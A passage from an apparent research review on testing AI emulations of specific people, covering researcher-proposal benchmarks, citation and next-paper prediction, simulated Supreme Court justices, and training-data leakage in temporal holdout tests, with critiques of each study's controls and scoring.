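These studies tested assistants, which should often ignore what they know about the user. An emulation's task is harder, because it has to ignore the person's old methods but keep the habits of thought behind them. The scores in the table fit a simple explanation in which pasting in any two papers lowers the score by a few tenths of a point, but papers from a nearby field also help enough to offset most of that loss.

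### Five scales for ways of thinking

Gu and colleagues expected similarity to the published solution to miss something, since a model might reason like the researcher and still arrive at a different method. They therefore had GPT-5-nano score each proposal on five "cognitive" scales:

- premise, or how the researcher frames problems
- strategy, such as preferring theory to practical performance
- logic, or how the researcher builds an argument
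- keywords
- avoidance of methods the researcher has criticised

Here the results are mixed. The researcher's earlier papers changed the scores as follows, compared with no history:

| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Strategy | +0.08 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Logic | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Keywords | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
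| Avoidance | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 improved on all five. Avoidance improved in all 19 models, and was also higher in every model than with other researchers' papers. The avoidance result is the benchmark's best evidence that something specific to the individual carries over to a new topic.

A proposal can avoid a method simply because it is about something else. When Gemma 7B, an older Google model, received other researchers' papers, its similarity score fell from 3.15 to 1.80, below the level for merely working in the same broad field. Its scores on the first four scales fell to about 2, but its avoidance score rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.16.

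The scales also favour a model that has read the researcher's earlier papers. The judge uses a profile of the researcher, which a language model writes by looking for features of the test paper that also appear in the researcher's past work. A proposal that repeats phrases and preferences from earlier papers can therefore score well even if the researcher would have handled the new problem differently.

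An even bigger problem is that the generic model, GPT-5.1 with no history, averaged 4.18 out of 5 across the five scales, compared with 4.22 when it had the researcher's earlier papers. A score of 3 is meant for work that any researcher in the field could have written, which is what a generic model should produce. Either the background passage reveals a lot about the researcher, or the judge gives high marks to any competent proposal.

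Long answers may also inflate the scores. The real approach and solution together average about 200 tokens, while GPT-5.1's printed example has eight numbered sections, from data collection to deployment. A proposal that lists many methods has more chances to include one that the judge recognises. Gu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5-nano agreed with human judges on any of these scales, or how the scores change when all the answers are the same length.

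### Human ratings

Three senior PhD students rated proposals from GPT-5.1 and the larger Qwen3-235B, using one test paper for each of the 100 researchers:

| Model and history | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Simple imitation of past work | Attempted transfer, but failed | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, test topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
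| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, test topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

With papers on earlier topics, the raters saw a successful transfer of the researcher's way of thinking in none of Qwen's 100 proposals and two of GPT-5.1's 100. The 95% intervals are roughly 0 to 4% and 0 to 7%, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

The human and machine ratings are hard to reconcile. GPT-5-nano gave GPT-5.1's proposals an average score of 4.22, which is above the level at which a proposal is supposed to capture the researcher's core ways of thinking. The students judged that proposals did this in 2% of cases. They may have applied a much stricter standard, but if so, the machine scores can't be taken at face value.

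The students agreed only moderately in their ratings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is also hard to tell from a finished text whether the model imitated past work or tried but failed to transfer a way of thinking.

More importantly, the students didn't rate the generic model's proposals or the researchers' real ones. If they had recognised a researcher's way of thinking in only 30% of genuine papers, the 2% result would look less poor. The history would have contributed nothing if they had also recognised it in 2% of the generic model's proposals.

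### Does fine-tuning carry over?

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned the two small models on the earlier topics and tested them on the new one. In one version, they trained separate weights for each researcher. In the other, they trained a single model on all the researchers and gave it a written profile of the one to imitate.

| Method | Llama: word overlap | Llama: similarity | Qwen3: word overlap | Qwen3: similarity |
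|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22.1 | 3.22 | 23.1 | 3.41 |
| Fine-tuned on one researcher | 22.5 | 3.21 | 23.4 | 3.43 |
| Fine-tuned on all researchers | 28.0 | 3.03 | 27.2 | 2.99 |
| Several rounds of guided rewriting | 19.4 | 3.24 | 20.9 | 3.64 |

Training on one researcher changed very little. Most of the cognitive scores rose, but by 0.16 at most. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because there was so little training data. Researchers had about 19 papers each. If each researcher's groups of papers were similar in size, about 11 papers were on earlier topics, and their approaches and solutions total only about 2,000 tokens, compared with three million for the Dennett emulation. The experiment doesn't show whether training on a researcher's complete papers, talks and emails would carry over better to new topics.

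Training on all the researchers had a larger effect. Word overlap with the real text rose by four to six points, but similarity and nine of the ten cognitive scores fell. The exception was Llama's score for avoidance, the scale that rose when Gemma's proposals deteriorated.

Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people averages out what is distinctive about each person. Another possibility is that the model learned to write like the introduction to a paper. Such text is short and uses the expected vocabulary, which raises word overlap but gives a generous judge less to reward. Cutting the untrained model's answers to the same length would help decide between these explanations. Either way, the pattern resembles the one in the private messages, where fine-tuning reproduced style better than opinions.

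Guided rewriting did best. The model drafts a proposal using a personality profile of the researcher, looks up relevant details in the researcher's past papers, and revises the draft. It then rewrites it as the named researcher, following a profile of that person's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and dislikes. Qwen3 scored 3.64 for similarity with this method, 0.23 higher than with no history, so a description of how someone works may be more useful on a new topic than two pasted papers.

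However, Llama gained only 0.02, and several rounds of revision could improve a proposal regardless of whose profile the model uses. Gu and colleagues didn't run the same procedure with another researcher's profile, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using the right person's. The rise in the cognitive scores is even less informative, because the profile has the same five headings as the judge's scales.

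### Whose ideas are in the test papers?

The benchmark treats a paper's introduction as a record of its first author's thinking. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion, revision and the conventions of the field also shape these texts. Supervisors and co-authors often contribute the central idea, and researchers often change topic when they change collaborators, so a model could extrapolate perfectly from someone's earlier work and still miss an idea that came from a new colleague.

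In the appendix's GPT-5.1 example, the benchmark seems to have compared a proposal based on one researcher's papers with a paper that another researcher led, despite its first-author rule. The test paper, *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2019), reports on a 2014 competition to detect sentiment in tweets. Its first author is Sara Rosenthal, but the two earlier papers in the prompt appear to be by the second author, Preslav Nakov, since one of them cites work by Nakov and Hearst as its authors' own.

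The content also matched poorly. Rosenthal and colleagues' "solution" was to extend a collection of labelled messages and run the competition again, whereas GPT-5.1 proposed a program for detecting sentiment. That was reasonable given the background it was given, since it could not have inferred a competition from Nakov's papers on the meanings of words.

A 2014 paper is also an odd way to test a 2025 model on someone's newest topic. The students collected the most cited papers first, which favours older work that has had time to gather citations. The models may well have been trained on such papers, and a background passage copied word for word could help them recall the rest. That would raise the score the models get without the researcher's earlier papers and leave less for those papers to add.

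Even without such recall, a topic that is new to a researcher is often familiar to the rest of the field. A model trained on hundreds of papers about sentiment in tweets can propose a sensible method without knowing anything about Nakov. An emulated alignment researcher would be most useful on problems that nobody has solved, where the generic model has no such literature to draw on. The benchmark can't show whether knowledge of the person would matter more on those problems.

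## Predicting what a researcher will publish next

The benchmark of 217 AI researchers tested models on papers that were often years old. A temporal holdout is stricter, and it can compare a model's predictions with what the person published next, so nobody has to judge what that person might have done.

Existing tests on researchers measure how well a publication record predicts what its author will publish next, without building a full emulation. An emulation built from the same record would have to rely on the same information. So far, the record seems useful for predicting the subject of the next paper, but adds little about its content once the subject is known.

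### Which older papers will the next one cite?

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, used citations as a sign of a researcher's direction. They took pairs of consecutive papers with the same last author, who in many sciences heads the laboratory. A program receives what that researcher published before the first paper, but not the title, text or co-authors of the second. It then ranks a pool of 2.33 million papers, leaving out any that appeared too late, by how likely the second paper is to cite them. The test set contains 140,278 such cases.

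Researchers who cite the same favourites every time would make this easy, so the main score counts only works the researcher had not cited before. A stricter version also excludes works that the researcher's recent co-authors had cited, since a colleague could have passed them on. The table shows how often three of the methods put at least one correct work in their top 100:

| Method | Any work the next paper cites | New to the researcher | Also new to recent co-authors |
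|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited papers, whoever the researcher is | 7.01% | 5.21% | 2.50% |
| Similarity of text (SPECTER2) | 37.43% | 32.28% | 28.99% |
| Citation links (personalised PageRank) | 46.25% | 37.18% | 31.05% |

SPECTER2 compares titles and abstracts by turning them into lists of numbers. The PageRank method follows citation links outwards from the researcher's own papers, and its score drops the most when familiar works are excluded.

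Including one correct work among 100 predictions is an easy standard to meet. On average, SPECTER2's top 100 contained only 9% of the new works that the next paper cited.

The test's definition of "new" is also broad. The cutoff falls before the first paper of the pair, so a work the researcher cited in that paper and again in the next can count as new. And researchers who stay on one subject for ten years keep citing papers they haven't cited before, because other people keep publishing on it. The test therefore shows that a program can go beyond a researcher's old bibliographies, but not that it can follow the researcher to a new topic.

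Many citations are only background, so Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had shaped their papers. SPECTER2 found at least one of these works in 52% of 1,633 cases, but excluding works the researcher had already cited lowered this to 30%. In computer science and mathematics the figures were 32% and 16%, though these come from only 65 and 44 cases.

### Histories of similar researchers

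The benchmark includes a large control that uses other people's publication histories. For each researcher, the team chose the three people with the most similar histories from those in the same field who had roughly as many papers and had none in common with the researcher. They then ran the same programs on those histories. On a measure that rewards placing correct works near the top, predictions from the researcher's own history scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as predictions from the others' histories.

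Pandey and colleagues conclude that the signal is personal. This is true in the sense that the broad field can't explain it, but the comparison with similar researchers may be a weaker control than it sounds. With SPECTER2, a researcher's own history found a new work 27 percentage points more often than the similar researchers' histories did. That leaves the latter at about 5%, no better than the list of most-cited papers, so those researchers probably weren't working on very similar problems. Excluding everyone who had shared a paper with the researcher also removed many of the people closest in subject.

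The comparison therefore can't separate a researcher's taste from their niche. If only one of two heart disease researchers works on zebrafish heart valves, a program can find better references for that researcher just by knowing this.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the result. Models such as SPECTER2 may have been trained on papers from the test period, but BM25, a word-matching formula that uses no pretrained model, also did much better with the researcher's own history.

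### Finding a person's later papers with the names removed

*KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends new AI papers. An appendix reports a test closer to emulation, in which a program tried to identify each researcher's later papers. The team took papers that 4,777 authors had written up to the end of June 2026, then collected 4,026 papers from July to October and hid the authors' names. For each author, the program averaged the lists of numbers representing the earlier papers, giving recent ones more weight, and ranked the later papers by their similarity to this average.

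The score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each author, one takes the position of the first paper in the ranking that really is theirs, divides 1 by it, and averages the results. If the first correct papers for three authors are in positions 1, 4 and 50, the score is

(1/1 + 1/4 + 1/50) / 3 ≈ 0.42

The score, which Chen and colleagues multiply by 100, was 4.81 when the program had only the titles of an author's earlier papers and 8.29 when it also had the abstracts. A random order would score about 0.2 for an author with one paper in the pool and 0.4 for an author with two. With abstracts, the top 50 contained 23% of an author's later papers on average, compared with 14% with titles alone and about 1% by chance.

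The measure gives most of the credit to the first few positions, so a score of 8.29 doesn't mean that the correct paper typically came twelfth. The score would be about the same if the correct paper came first for one author in twelve and hundreds of places down for everyone else.

The rise from 4.81 to 8.29 suggests that builders should collect more than titles. When co-authors' histories were added, the score fell slightly to 8.18.

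However, the program's task was easier than forecasting, because it could read the finished title and abstract and only had to work out whose they were. The histories also covered at most nine months, and the later papers appeared within four months after that, so many of these projects were probably already under way at the cutoff. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the target as continuity.

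Prolific authors seem to be harder to match. In a related test on randomly withheld papers, authors with one other paper in the library scored 24.36 and authors with at least ten scored 7.30. A second paper often follows directly from the first, but an average of many projects may not resemble any of them. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of this problem with averages when they tested SPECTER2 on the works that authors said had shaped their papers. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.092 (not multiplied by 100) with one average per researcher and 0.202 with up to 16 separate averages for different lines of work. An emulation based on one summary of a person could have the same weakness, especially if the person has written on many subjects.

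### Individuals, teams and whole fields

Forecasts of research often concern something larger than a person. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, set seven tasks using about 98,000 recent AI papers:

| Task | Whose future it concerns |
|---|---|
| Name a paper's other authors, given the first | One researcher |
| Pick the earlier works most important to a paper, given its authors | A team |
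| Write a paper's title and abstract, given its most important references | A team |
| Predict a finished paper's citations in its first year | The paper's readers |
| Predict which older papers others will build on together with it | The paper's readers |
| Predict which topics will grow or shrink | The whole field |
| Predict which pairs of topics will grow or shrink | The whole field |

Only the first three tasks have much bearing on emulating people. On the first two, predicting that researchers would repeat their past choices was hard to beat. Ranking candidate coauthors by how often they had already written with the first author scored 0.40 out of 1, and the best system scored 0.49. Ranking earlier works by how often the team had already cited them scored 0.10, and the best systems scored 0.15.

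The third task is the closest to emulation. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote a title and abstract from the key references, and a judge model scored their similarity to the real ones from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.64. Adding the authors' own earlier papers raised it to 5.72, closing less than 2% of the gap to 10. Adding other papers related to the references gave 5.59, so the gain may still come partly from information specific to the authors. GPT-5's training data ended before the test period, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

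Some of GPT-5's score of 5.64 comes from continuity in the literature. A random paper from the same broad category scored 1.27, while one of the key references, submitted unchanged as the forecast, scored 4.31. That reference therefore achieved about 70% of GPT-5's improvement over the random paper.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) tests forecasts of the work of research communities rather than individual researchers. In its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, a model reads the recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and proposes five ideas. A judge model then looks for matching papers from the next three to four months. For the best system, at least one of the five ideas matched a paper in 95% of 624 trials.

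This doesn't mean a model could predict an individual's next paper nearly as well. The average trial had 313 later papers that an idea could match. If an idea had an independent 1% chance of matching each paper, it would match at least one of the 313 about 96% of the time. If a researcher published only three papers in that period, it would match at least one of them about 3% of the time.

Broad forecasts also matched later papers more often, just as vague answers did well in the Dennett quiz. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general some of the forecasts were, without showing it the later papers. About 41% of the most general group had matches, compared with 21% of the most specific. The judge also counts continuations of existing work as matches, so a forecast can succeed without anticipating anything new.

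### When carrying on is the best forecast

The main weakness of testing only against later work (a temporal holdout) is that people tend to continue what they were doing. A program that predicts more of the same will often be right, even if it can't predict how the person would approach an unfamiliar problem.

A simple check is to score later texts separately according to their distance from everything the person had written before:

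distance of a later text = 1 − its highest similarity to any earlier text

Li and colleagues calculate this kind of distance for their models' forecasts, using the earlier papers on the topic. To check for continuity, one would calculate it for the person's real later texts. The formula uses the closest earlier text because an average can hide a sequel. Suppose the results for 100 later texts were as follows:

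| Later texts | Number | Emulation correct | Generic model correct | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to an earlier text | 60 | 48 (80%) | 33 (55%) | 25 points |
| Far from every earlier text | 40 | 16 (40%) | 16 (40%) | 0 points |
| All | 100 | 64 (64%) | 49 (49%) | 15 points |

In this invented example, the overall gain of 15 points comes entirely from sequels. Knowing the person made no difference on the more distant texts.

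The tester must score the generic model on both groups, since distant texts may be harder for any model. The tester should choose the dividing line between near and distant texts before seeing the scores, and measure distance from everything the emulation received, including drafts and emails. One person will usually have few distant texts, so a reliable result may require pooling data from many people.

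This check detects new subjects but not changes of mind. An essay that retracts last year's argument will use many of the same words, so it will count as close. Someone therefore has to read the close texts and note which ones depart from the person's earlier position.

A program that repeats the person's most recent view is another useful baseline for the emulation, as it is with the policy ratings. If someone keeps their view on nine questions out of ten, that program scores 90%, and an emulation with the same score could have missed every change.

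### Choosing a subject and having something to say about it

Predicting an author's next essay means predicting both what they will write about and what they think about it. A combined score doesn't show which prediction was wrong. If an emulation predicts the subject correctly 20% of the time, and the main claim in 60% of those cases, it gets both right only 12% of the time. That figure alone would make the emulation look useless, although it might be quite helpful to someone who chose the subject themselves.

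Much of the difficulty in the citation benchmark comes from not knowing the next paper's subject. Pandey and colleagues repeated their test after adding the next paper's title to the researcher's history. SPECTER2 then found a new work in 54% of cases, up from 32%, and in 65% when they also added the abstract. Using another researcher's title from the same field and year slightly lowered the scores, so the gain came from knowing this particular project. The team didn't report results for the title alone, so it's unclear how much the researcher's history still helps once the subject is known.

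A researcher's past writing often isn't enough to predict their next subject, because people change direction when they win a grant, meet a new collaborator or read surprising news. An emulation that fails to foresee these events may still judge arguments as the person would. To test its judgment, evaluators should give it the subject and any new facts the person had, then ask for a conclusion.

Even then, the later texts are a selective sample. People mostly publish on subjects where they think they have something to add, while users of an emulation might ask it about anything, including questions that would have bored the person it emulates. Tests where someone else chooses the topic, such as predicting judges' votes, avoid this problem.

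Choosing problems well is valuable in itself, and an emulation that only answers questions wouldn't do it. This skill is worth testing separately, for example by asking the emulation to choose among several projects that were open to the person at the time.

### Model-written texts change less over the years

An emulation also has to account for changes in the person. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (April 2026), Cao, Go and colleagues compared how human and machine writing changes over time. They collected 6,086 texts, including scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles, written by 412 people between 2012 and 2024. For every text, three older models each wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same topic keywords. To measure change, the team averaged each year's texts into one list of numbers and added up the distances between consecutive years.

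The human series moved further in meaning than the model's for 75 to 85% of authors, depending on the model, but further in vocabulary for only 20 to 33%. Giving the model summaries of what it had written in earlier years didn't close the gap.

The models had received the topics of the human texts, so they followed the same changes of subject, but they still moved less. Ajith and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had their systems generate a year of imaginary AI papers. The generated papers were less varied than the real ones and grew more similar to earlier generated papers as the year went on.

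But the distances measured by Cao and colleagues don't necessarily reflect people changing their minds. The 100 scientists each contributed one abstract a year for five years, and two consecutive abstracts can be far apart just because the author has two unrelated projects. Shuffling the order of each author's abstracts would help distinguish this from a lasting change in outlook. If the total distance stayed the same, it would reflect the variety of the author's work more than its development.

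The models weren't emulations either. Some prompts included one or two human examples as a guide to style, but the summaries of earlier years came from the model's own texts. The team didn't fine-tune a model on any author's writing, and acknowledges that fine-tuning might capture human change better.

The finding is still a reason not to expect an emulation to keep up unaided with the person it emulates. Its weights and archive stay as they were when it was built, while the person goes on reading, arguing and making mistakes. Asking it to write as the person would three years from now may change its wording more than its opinions. A test should therefore report scores by time since the cutoff, to show how quickly the emulation goes out of date.

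The test should also distinguish between two reasons an emulation might fall behind the person's current views. The emulation may lack information that changed the person's mind, or it may have the information and respond to it differently than the person did. To find out which, testers could give it the papers and events that the person cites as reasons for the change, but not the person's new conclusion. If its answers still reflect the old view, updating its archive with news alone won't be enough.

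## Predicting Supreme Court justices in later cases

Judges have less choice of subject than researchers do. US Supreme Court justices choose which appeals to hear, but other people bring the disputes, and each justice then has to vote on nearly every case.

Justices' votes are public and dated, so it is easy to test an emulation on votes cast after the material used to build it. All nine justices also answer the same question from the same briefs, so the other eight can serve as controls. If an emulation of Elena Kagan matches Samuel Alito's votes as often as it matches hers, it has learned how the Court tends to vote but nothing specific to Kagan.

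Two studies from 2026 tested simulations of Supreme Court justices on later cases. One used a profile of a justice's earlier opinions to predict the justice's side in a case, and found that the profile helped somewhat. The other simulated the justices' questions to lawyers. Law students and researchers often found the simulated questions more realistic than the real ones, but the study hardly tested whether it mattered which justice the model was simulating.

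### Why a high score can mean little

The justices agree more often than their reputation suggests. According to City Journal, the Court issued 56 signed opinions in argued cases in the 2025–26 term. Of these, 25 were unanimous and six were 8–1. Suppose that all nine justices voted every time and that the other 25 cases split 6–3. The votes would then be as follows:

| Cases | Number | Votes | Votes with the majority |
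|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 25 | 225 | 225 |
| 8–1 | 6 | 54 | 48 |
| Other divided cases, assumed 6–3 | 25 | 225 | 150 |
| All | 56 | 504 | 423 |

A program that correctly guessed the winner of every case and predicted that all nine justices voted for that side would be right on 423 of 504 votes, or 84%, without distinguishing between the justices. Guessing every winner is unrealistic, but even a crude rule does fairly well. Zambrano (2025) notes in *The Judge Variable* that always predicting a win for the petitioner, the side that brought the appeal, is right nearly 68% of the time.

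Suppose an emulation correctly identifies 30 of the 81 dissenting votes but mistakes 10 majority votes for dissents. Its net gain of 20 correct predictions raises the overall score by only 4 points, but raises the score on the 31 divided cases from 71% to 78%. Unanimous cases can't show whether an emulation can tell the justices apart, so testers should leave them out of this comparison.

Even divided cases don't test every justice equally well. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in the 2024–25 term Ketanji Brown Jackson was in the majority in 72% of all cases but only 53% of divided ones. Always predicting that she would join the majority was therefore little better than chance in divided cases. But Chief Justice John Roberts was in the majority in 92% of divided cases, so the same rule would look like an excellent emulation of him. A fair test would report each justice separately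 and compare the score with how often that justice joins the majority.

### Profiles built from earlier opinions

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used only divided cases in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. Their test set has 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. For each of 11 justices, they selected the five most recent cases in which the justice wrote the Court's opinion and the five most recent in which the justice wrote the dissent.

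For each case, a model had to predict how the justices who wrote the two opinions answered the central yes-or-no question. It received the facts, the question and a profile of one justice, but not the justice's name. The profile consists of 14 numbers, each placing the justice between two opposing views on an issue such as whether to follow a law's text or its purpose, whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves, or how far courts should defer to the government.

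To build the profile, a language model reads the opinions that the justice wrote before the date of the target case. On each of the 14 scales it gives an opinion −1 for one view, +1 for the other, or 0 if the opinion favours neither. The profile averages the scores that aren't zero. If a justice's four earlier opinions scored −1, −1, +1 and 0 on text against purpose, the profile would contain

(−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ −0.33

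which is a mild preference for text.

Averaged over ten models, the results were as follows:

| Justice to predict | Correct without profile | Correct with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Court's opinion | 90.88% | 82.94% |
| Author of the dissent | 9.12% | 40.55% |
| Both together | 50.00% | 61.74% |

Without a profile, the model scores 50% by design. It sees identical text for both authors, who took opposite sides, so its answer must be right for one and wrong for the other. A program that always predicts the majority's side also scores 50%, which removes the base-rate problem.

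The two authors also serve as a control for each other, because only the profile differs between their prompts. If the profiles carried no information, a model would get both authors right about as often as it got both wrong. Since the two accuracies add up to 100% plus the difference between these shares, the difference is

82.94% + 40.55% − 100% ≈ 23%

On average, the models gave the two justices different answers and got both right in at least 23% of cases. But when given a dissenter's profile, they still predicted the majority's side about 59% of the time.

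Results varied a lot by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71.21%, while GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models tested, reached 51.52%. The paper's margins of error account for variation across repeated runs but not for the choice of cases. If a model gives the two authors different answers in 40% of the 110 cases, the 95% interval for its gain over 50% is about plus or minus 5.5 points. The average gain of 11.74 points is well above that margin, but Luna's gain of 1.52 points is within it.

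Zheng and colleagues also tried giving more weight to recent opinions, as a reader had suggested for the Dennett emulation. Halving an opinion's weight every five years raised the average gain only from 11.7 to 11.9 points. Using only the latest score on each scale lowered the gain to 8.8. A single opinion, even the most recent one, seems to be a poor guide to a justice's general views.

The profiles have a cutoff date, but the models could still have learned the outcomes of later cases in training. The latest case in the dataset was decided in June 2025, before any of the ten models was released, and their 91% agreement with the Court without a profile suggests that they were often reproducing a known outcome. Later information may also have affected the profiles. The labelling model was instructed to ignore a justice's reputation, but its training data probably included years of commentary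 on that justice's whole career, which could have influenced how it labelled an early opinion.

### A person or a political side?

A profile could help simply by showing whether a justice is liberal or conservative. One of the 14 scales measures almost exactly that. Removing it left a gain of 10.14 points, compared with 11.9 for the full profile weighted towards recent opinions. But several of the other 13 scales, such as those on equality and on whether the Constitution evolves, also tend to separate liberals from conservatives, so they could still reveal the justice's political side.

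Swapping profiles between allies would be a better check. Testers could give the model Sonia Sotomayor's profile when predicting Elena Kagan's votes and see whether accuracy falls. Cases in which the two voted differently would be the most useful. There should be enough disagreements that don't follow political lines, because only about 14% of the Court's merits decisions from 2020 to 2024 split along ideological lines, according to SCOTUSblog data reported by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. If slightly more than half of all decisions were divided, as in 2025–26, ideological splits made up about a quarter of the divided ones. Zheng and colleagues don't report separate results for the other divided decisions.

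The profile has an advantage over the material in most of the earlier experiments because it contains no passages that a model could copy. To predict a vote on tax procedure, a model has to apply 14 general tendencies to the new facts. The test isn't topic-disjoint, though, since the average may include earlier opinions on the same area of law. Recalculating the profile without those opinions would show how much of the gain carries over to a new subject.

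Further evidence comes from judges who repeatedly decide the same kind of dispute. Zambrano trained a separate statistical model on the child custody rulings of each of 13 French appeal judges, and one pooled model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The models predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both. With one standard method, all 13 judges' own models predicted their held-out rulings better than the pooled model did. With each of two other methods, this was true for nine judges. The average advantage was roughly 3 to 6 points on a 100-point score that weights the three outcomes equally.

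This supports the idea that judges have individual habits a model can learn from a few hundred decisions. But part of the advantage may come from siblings being split between the training and test data. Each child counts as a separate ruling, these judges' cases involved 1.8 children on average, and the paper doesn't describe keeping siblings together. A judge's own model could therefore have trained on the ruling for a test child's sibling, which wasn't in the pooled model's training data. The study also doesn't test later rulings or new topics, because the held-out rulings weren't later than the training rulings and all of them concerned custody.

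### Simulated questions at oral argument

Before the Supreme Court decides a case, lawyers for each side argue it aloud while the justices interrupt with questions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could play the justices so that lawyers with little money could practise. The models received the facts, the legal question and the transcript up to a particular justice's turn, then wrote what that justice would say next.

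The basic prompt named the justice. Another version added a short profile that the researchers had written from legal scholarship. Kagan's profile, for example, describes her as a pragmatist who cares about a decision's practical consequences. A third included an instruction to challenge even small errors, as a judge in a student competition might. Some models also worked as agents that could search documents and look up the justice's voting record.

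The test set has 62 cases. The main text says they were argued in the first half of 2024, but the appendix describes transcripts from the 2024–25 session. The appendix is probably right, because the examples include *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Zuch*, which the Court heard in January 2025. If so, the arguments came after the developers' stated training cutoffs for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (late 2023) and gpt-oss-120b (mid-2024). Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff of January 2025 falls in the middle of the session, so its training data may include some of the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the cutoffs.

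The agents' searchable documents were another possible source of leakage. They included web pages that Google returned for each case, and the paper mentions no limit on the pages' dates. An agent could have read a justice's questions in an article about the oral argument.

Law students and graduate researchers in AI and law compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one. The justices' real remarks won 41.1% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Four of the eight simulators did better, led by the Gemini agent at 55.6%. Zhang and colleagues point out that real justices also make procedural or neutral comments, while the models had instructions to probe the argument every time. The raters may have rewarded what they expected a justice to do, much as the experts on Dennett chose answers that resembled his books. The ranking also depends on only 19 points in the arguments,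 since the justices and each simulator were in 152 comparisons, eight at each point.

The researchers also had a model write provocative remarks for the lawyers, to see whether the simulated justices would object. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40% of the rude remarks. They reacted to fewer than 10% of the remarks in which lawyers contradicted the justice's politics or abandoned their own side. A real justice would probably have objected more often, but the remarks were invented, so no record exists of a justice responding to them.

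The measures of usefulness covered the legal issues raised, the variety of questions, the tone, and whether the model detected faulty reasoning. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues in the real transcript. But each simulator got 27 attempts per section of argument, three for each of the nine justices, and the score pooled them all. The score therefore shows whether a simulator would have warned a lawyer about an issue, which is what matters for practice, but not whether, for example, the simulated Kagan raised the issues that the real Kagan did.

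The tone of the questions gives a little evidence that the models capture individual justices. GPT-4o wrote more neutral questions for Roberts than for Alito, consistent with earlier research on the two justices' behavior. Adding the written profiles didn't noticeably change the tone, perhaps because the models could already imitate the justices from their names alone. For the same reason, the basic prompt isn't a generic baseline. Asking the models to play an unnamed justice would have provided one.

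Zhang and colleagues could run the missing control on data they already have. Their list of issues records which justices raised each one, so they could check whether the simulated Kagan covers Kagan's issues better than the simulated Alito does.

### What votes and questions leave out

A vote records a justice's conclusion but not the reasons for it. Two justices can vote for the same side for different reasons, such as one thinking the law is clear and the other thinking the lower court lacked the power to hear the case. For this reason, when Zheng and colleagues tried adding opinions that a justice had joined but not written, they excluded justices who had also written or joined a separate opinion in the case. The joined opinion alone wouldn't capture those justices' positions.

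A question shows more of the justice's thinking, but it can be misleading. A justice may press a lawyer on a point to help the lawyer, to test a position the justice rejects, or to send a message to a colleague. The emulation also sees the lawyer's last answer, from which anyone who knows the law can often guess the next question.

A justice writing an opinion has to do much more than vote. The justice must choose which considerations to discuss, as any essayist does, but must also explain why contrary precedents don't control the case and state a rule for later cases. Someone consulting an emulated researcher would usually want this kind of reasoning, because a yes or no alone gives them nothing to check or build on.

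Dissents would be a good test of whether an emulation of a justice holds up in later cases. A justice writing for the majority may soften an opinion to keep colleagues' votes, while a dissenter has less need to compromise, though law clerks help with both. Researchers could give the emulation the briefs and the oral argument transcript and have it write the dissent. Readers with legal training could then compare its grounds with those in the real dissent. Emulations of other justices who dissented in the same case would serve as controls.

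Three law-trained annotators have already labelled the 220 opinions in Zheng and colleagues' test set on all 14 scales, which provides part of the scoring material. They could label an emulation's drafts in the same way. But any two of them agreed on only 69% of the labels, so even a perfect copy of a justice's reasoning would probably not score much higher.

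## Later writing in the training data

A test on later writing, such as a justice's next dissent, can be invalid if the underlying model's training cutoff is later than the holdout date. The model may have learned what the person wrote between the two dates even though the builder withheld it, and the builder usually can't choose the cutoff.

Suppose a builder emulates an economist using everything the economist published before 2024, then tests the emulation against a June 2024 essay in which the economist drops a long-standing objection to a wealth tax. The builder's archive contains only the objection, but the underlying model's training cutoff is January 2025, so its training data may include the essay. If the emulation now supports the tax, its score doesn't show whether it worked out how the economist would respond to new evidence or repeated the essay.

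### How the answer gets in

The essay is the most obvious source of leakage, but removing it from the training data wouldn't be enough. Newspapers may have reported the economist's change of mind, and critics may have replied to it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) call text written between the two dates "bridge" data and point out that it can reveal an answer even if it never contains the test question.

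An opinion can appear in interviews, talks and drafts before it is officially published. A model with a January 2025 cutoff could have been trained on the argument of a March 2025 essay if the economist had made it on a podcast the previous November. The relevant date is therefore when the opinion first became public.

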